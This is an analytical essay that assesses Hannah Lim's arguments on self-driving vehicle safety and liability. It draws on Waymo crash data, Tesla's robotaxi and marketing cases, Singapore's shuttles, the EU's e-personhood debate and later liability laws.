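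The choice of which human drivers to compare with also matters. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, and someone might reasonably expect a taxi to match a sober professional. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to make that comparison on real roads. For a decision on deployment, though, the actual mix of drivers is a sensible place to start, because the taxis would replace their driving. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles at the benchmark rate, there would have been about 840 more crashes with injuries, 55 of them serious or fatal, so waiting for proof about deaths before deploying would have meant more people getting hurt.

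For injuries, this is enough to overturn Lim's 2018 finding, but only for Waymo on city streets in five warm places. It doesn't show that self-driving vehicles in general are safe, because Waymo uses its own sensors, maps and software, and competitors' vehicles may crash at different rates.

### Tesla's robotaxi

In October 2024 Tesla unveiled the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Reuters collected reactions and took its headline, "sci-fi smoke and mirrors", from Matthew Wansley, a law professor in New York. Lim told Reuters that the two seats were "probably the least of the problems", because the technology was not quite there yet. If the car had neither radar nor lidar, she doubted that it could sense its surroundings properly, and in that case "no AI algorithm is going to help you drive that car safely".

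A week later Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and its head of vehicle engineering claimed that its existing cars were capable of autonomy. Axios' *Tesla's robots and self-driving cars vs. the world* (2024) states that this was untrue. Federal regulators were investigating Tesla's driver assistance at the time, after a series of fatal collisions.

Lim's reasoning is sound up to a point, since a planner cannot avoid something the sensors have missed, but she did not show that cameras alone must miss too much. People drive mainly by sight, and the crashes she had studied do not settle whether cameras are enough. The Williston car had radar as well as a camera and still failed to detect a lorry. The Uber car also had lidar and detected the pedestrian in good time, but then did the wrong thing. Extra sensors help only if the software uses them well, much as Seng argued in his review of her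 book.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using Model Y cars instead of the Cybercab, with an employee monitoring each ride from the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without a monitor. Only these rides can test Lim's doubt, because a monitor who stops the car in time prevents a crash that would otherwise appear in the statistics. To answer her with figures like Waymo's, Tesla would need tens of millions of miles without a monitor and a benchmark for human drivers on the same streets.

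### Singapore's shuttles

Singapore, Lim's own country, has moved more slowly. Grab and the American start-up nuTonomy launched the world's first robotaxi trials there in 2016, but a full service never followed. In *Tough questions lie ahead as Singapore accelerates push for driverless vehicles*, Kok (2025) described the government's second attempt, in which autonomous shuttles would run on short, fixed routes in Punggol, at first without passengers. They would carry a safety officer until the technology had proved safe enough for remote operators to take over.

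Grab and ComfortDelGro have since offered free public rides there, so the plan has reached its passenger stage. But the shuttles are not yet fully self-driving while an officer supervises on board, and their safety record depends partly on that officer. Like the Uber operator at Tempe, the officer must watch a machine that rarely needs intervention, and boredom is a real risk.

Kok thought definitive proof that such vehicles outperform human drivers was still a long way off. Waymo's results suggest this was too pessimistic about injuries in the cities where it operates, but they are weak evidence about another manufacturer's shuttle on Singapore's roads. A few shuttles on short routes will also take years to cover the 3.9 million miles needed even if they injure no one. So for some time Singapore will have to judge them mainly on tests, near misses and evidence from abroad.

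## Whether exaggerated claims mislead lawmakers, and what the law should do

Regulators with little local self-driving mileage to study, like Singapore's, have to rely partly on what manufacturers, journalists and academics tell them. Lim thinks much of that advice is unreliable. According to Žolnerčíková's review, she argues that manufacturers and the press exaggerate what self-driving vehicles can do, and that legal scholars repeat the exaggerations. Her book, which its publisher recommends to policy makers, implies that lawmakers then act on them, but neither reviewer mentions a law that Lim traced to exaggeration.

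### The evidence for each step

Tesla's missed forecasts are good evidence that manufacturers exaggerate. In *Inevitable or Not*, Whalen-Bridge analysed 51 press articles about self-driving vehicles in Singapore, published between 2014 and 2021, almost all by local outlets. Many were upbeat, and those that discussed safety did not always mention why people might worry. In one article about an Audi, readers were asked what they would do with an extra hour every day. When a nuTonomy test car hit a lorry in 2016, the company blamed "an extremely rare combination of software anomalies", and the coverage did not address why the two engineers on board had failed to prevent the crash.

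Readers were more sceptical than this coverage might suggest. Whalen-Bridge cites a 2018 survey by the insurer AIG in which only 32 per cent of Singapore's drivers expected driverless cars to be safer than the average driver, and 22 per cent expected them to be safer than their own driving.

Examples of legal scholars exaggerating are easy to find. Pearl (2020), in *Hands Off the Wheel*, wrote of the "coming extinction" of human-driven vehicles, which still make up nearly all traffic. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticises a different exaggeration. Some commentators expected so many injury claims against manufacturers that they wanted the US government to consider overriding the ordinary law on such claims, and Johnson argues that this is unwarranted. These examples show that the problem exists, but Lim's claim was about much of the legal literature.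 To establish that, someone would have to check the statements about the technology in a fair sample of articles.

The hardest part of Hannah Lim's argument to prove is that exaggerated claims mislead lawmakers. *Governing autonomous vehicles*, by Taeihagh and Hazel Si Min Lim (a different Lim), found that governments had mostly avoided strict rules in order to promote the technology. Chatham House describes national strategies that openly aim to spread AI through the whole economy, including one that proposed requiring AI in some publicly funded investments. Exaggerated claims could explain such policies, but so could ordinary competition for investment and jobs.

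Singapore's government shared the companies' enthusiasm, but Whalen-Bridge found that it did not repeat their claim that self-driving vehicles were inevitable. Officials said the outcome would depend on trials. When Parliament changed the Road Traffic Act in 2017, the government rejected a "completely laissez-faire approach" and chose light regulation. An official who knew the vehicles were unproven might also have chosen light rules for a small trial, so that choice alone doesn't show that anyone was misled.

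### The proposal for electronic persons

A better test is a proposal that experts attacked at the time for relying on exaggeration. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" (*Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, 2017). Such a robot would itself be liable for the damage it caused, much as a company is liable for its own debts.

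Parliament reasoned that robots which learn and make decisions are less and less like simple tools. The existing rules work when a victim can trace the harm to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. If the robot decided for itself, Parliament argued, the victim might have nobody to claim against. Electronic personality was the last of six options on its list, after ideas such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

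Suppose a delivery robot with electronic personality injures someone, causing €3 million in losses, but its fund holds only €1 million. Unless the law also makes the manufacturer or owner pay, the victim bears the remaining €2 million. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood*, critics including the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans and the roboticist Noel Sharkey feared that manufacturers would use robots' legal status to escape liability.

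Nevejans wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018), and Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts supported it. They said that Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and that its picture of robots was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. Their complaint is very close to Lim's, and it identifies the lawmakers concerned. Yet Žolnerčíková lists Parliament's robotics report among the documents missing from Lim's book, so Lim seems to have missed the best example available to her.

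The experts had a point. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, and later discusses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Parliament also claimed that traditional rules "will not suffice" for a robot that makes autonomous decisions, although it had just acknowledged that manufacturers and owners could be liable without fault.

But Parliament also described a robot's autonomy as "purely technological" and insisted that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human. In the annex setting out what it wanted in the new law, it asked for insurance and a fund but did not include electronic persons. Mady Delvaux, who led the work, said the point was to ensure that a robot remained "a machine with a human backing it". Someone could favour electronic personality simply as a way to compensate victims. The letter is good evidence that many experts thought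 lawmakers had been misled, but weaker evidence of how those lawmakers had formed their views.

Even if exaggeration influenced the 2017 text, the idea of legal personality for AI never became law, and lawmakers dropped it within four years. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the European Parliament decided that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Because harm can be hard to trace, Parliament chose to hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. The idea still has defenders, including Papakonstantinou and de Hert, who argue in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* (2020) that Parliament was wrong. But Pizzetti notes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that the EU now treats even the most advanced AI systems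 as products.

A more recent case shows more clearly how companies' claims can reach lawmakers. In May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year. More than 70 scientists sent a letter asking her to retract the statement, as reported in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the scientists traced her forecast to remarks by the heads of technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

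The scientists were right that these men had a commercial interest in the forecast, but that didn't make it wrong. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad two months after her speech, and has advanced much further in mathematics since. Lim's argument depends on lawmakers having relied on false claims, and knowing where a claim came from isn't enough to tell whether it was false.

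### Lim's legal proposals

Lawmakers have to decide who pays when a self-driving vehicle injures someone. Lim starts from negligence law. In her chapter on crashes, she separates failures of the sensors, the driving software and the car as a whole before assigning blame.

A formula that American judges sometimes use, from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, makes her distinction between hardware and software easier to see. It is careless to leave out a precaution if

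*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose a better lidar unit costs $200 per car, and tests show that it would prevent one serious injury for every 10,000 cars. (These numbers are invented.) If such an injury costs $5 million on average, *P* × *L* is $500, so leaving the unit out is careless.

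Now suppose the precaution is another 10,000 training pictures, at $1 per car. To apply the formula, a court needs to know how many injuries the pictures would prevent, and usually nobody can say. After a car has hit a crouching child, it is obvious which pictures were missing, but it is much harder to show that a careful engineer would have known to collect them beforehand. In her chapter on software, Lim found no verifiable standard for either the methods engineers use to develop it or the data it learns from.

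Product liability avoids some of this, because the victim does not have to prove carelessness. But under the EU's 1985 rules, which Lim examined, the victim still had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Those rules were written when products were mostly physical objects, and lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. It is also hard to say when a machine-learning program is defective, since even a very good one will sometimes mislabel a pedestrian.

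Lim therefore ends by arguing for active regulation, and Seng notes that she wants it for semi-autonomous vehicles as well as fully autonomous ones. The case for acting early is strong, because a court can rule only after somebody has been hurt. Before deployment, a regulator can require tests in difficult situations, records of the training data and limits on where a vehicle may drive. Requiring proof of a low death rate by then isn't feasible, because test fleets cannot drive far enough to provide it.

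Singapore's law reformers also preferred to begin with negligence. CMS Law-Now's *SAL Law Reform Committee report on autonomous vehicles* (2020) summarises a study for the Singapore Academy of Law that considered replacing fault with automatic compensation from a common fund. One worry was that the government would then have to screen out irresponsible manufacturers itself, and another was that most manufacturers are based abroad and might refuse to contribute. Keeping negligence seemed best to the committee, although features of the other systems might suit fully autonomous vehicles in the future.

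### What her reviewers objected to

Seng's point that extra sensors add noise is also a legal objection. If noise from a second lidar unit interferes with the software, the unit may prevent no injuries, and then leaving it out is not careless, however little it costs. Lim could reply that a manufacturer has to test the sensors and software together, and that the standard of care should apply to that testing. This reply is an inference from her argument, and it would again depend on standards for software, which she says are missing.

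He also complained that developers and their subcontractors appear in the book only "like hitch-hikers", although they decide how the sensors, maps, safety systems and controls work together. This criticism seems fair. At Tempe the car was Volvo's but the driving system was Uber's, so concentrating on the manufacturer risks examining the wrong company. Lim might answer that her reasoning also covers developers, because negligence can apply to anyone whose carelessness causes harm. Still, it would have helped if she had worked out how courts should divide the blame.

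Seng also wanted more on insurance and criminal liability. Britain passed a law on insurance in July 2018, two months after Lim's cut-off date. Under that law, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Lim could reply that insurance only settles who pays after a crash and doesn't give engineers a standard for careful work, though victims might reasonably care more about being paid.

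She has less of an answer on criminal liability. Investigators had criticised both Uber and the operator at the wheel over the Tempe death, but prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Žolnerčíková thought that Lim's unexplained choice of countries could mislead. Readers might conclude that countries missing from the book had no relevant rules, when Canada, China, Japan, Singapore and others had adopted or were preparing them. Singapore's absence is surprising because Lim works there. Lim could defend her use of Germany, because its detailed ethical guidelines gave her something specific to test against the technology. But if the book is meant to advise lawmakers, they need to know what other countries have tried. Žolnerčíková suspected that the short format left Lim too little room to explain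 herself.

### Laws and rulings since 2018

Britain has addressed both of Lim's concerns, exaggerated claims and regulation in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be authorised before it can legally drive itself, and the safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers. An authorised company, such as the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

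The Act also allows ministers to reserve words and symbols for authorised vehicles. Using them to sell driver assistance becomes a crime, as does marketing that is likely to make people think a vehicle can safely drive itself when it can't. In 2025 the government consulted on which words to reserve. At the time, it planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

California used existing consumer protection rules. In 2022 its Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers by calling its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". A judge agreed, and in December 2025 the department adopted a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, but gave the company time to change its marketing first. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and the department announced in February 2026 that it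 would not impose the suspension. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding of false advertising.

Buyers who sued Tesla themselves have found it harder. In October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers bring their claims together, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains that the court did so because nothing proved all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The drivers have since asked the full court to take up the case, Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports. The ruling was about who could sue together and doesn't clear Tesla's statements. It suggests that regulators are better placed than customers to deal with exaggeration, because a regulator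 can act against an advertisement without showing who read it.

The Benavides case arose from a crash in Florida in April 2019. A Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and a stop sign while its driver was reaching for his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

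The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), citing the American site Electrek, reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict. Failing that, they asked the court to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

The verdict shows that ordinary product liability can apply to driver-assistance software, although it took six years and the jury put most of the blame on the driver. It offers little guidance on cars with no driver to share the blame. The same report describes a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, which stalled in committee in March 2026. A firm that lobbies for Tesla in the state had recently begun working on this kind of liability. Lobbyists can take a company's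 case straight to legislators, so exaggerated claims can affect the law without first appearing in legal scholarship.

The EU has closed the gap in product liability most directly. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product and treats the developer as a manufacturer. It also covers defects that a company introduces in a later update. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, which matters when the manufacturer holds the training pictures. Courts can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies only to products that go on sale after that date, so someone hit by an older car will still have to use the 1985 rules.

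### The risk of understating AI

Lawmakers can also go wrong by being too skeptical of a technology. Chatham House recommended in 2023 that anyone judging whether a technology is ready should give its failures more weight than its successes. That is sensible when a mistake could kill someone, but it can delay a technology that saves lives. A legislator who had applied this rule to all self-driving vehicles as a group might have kept Waymo's taxis off the road because of the fatal crash involving Uber's test car.

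Scepticism can also leave a government unprepared for dangers. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, advised public bodies in January 2026 that AI was near the point where expectations most exceed what it can do, and that the belief that human-level AI was imminent was unfounded. Much of her practical advice is good. She tells officials to ask what evidence a company has for its claims, whether anyone independent has tested the product, and what happens if it fails. But an official who took only her general message would be inclined to dismiss any alarming announcement, including a true one.

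Lawmakers can arrange their own tests of AI rather than simply believe or dismiss what companies say. In 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require the Department of Energy to run an evaluation programme for the most advanced AI systems, and would bar developers that did not take part from deploying theirs. Lim also wants regulators to act before harm occurs, but she was worried about AI's limitations rather than the capabilities that concerned the senators.
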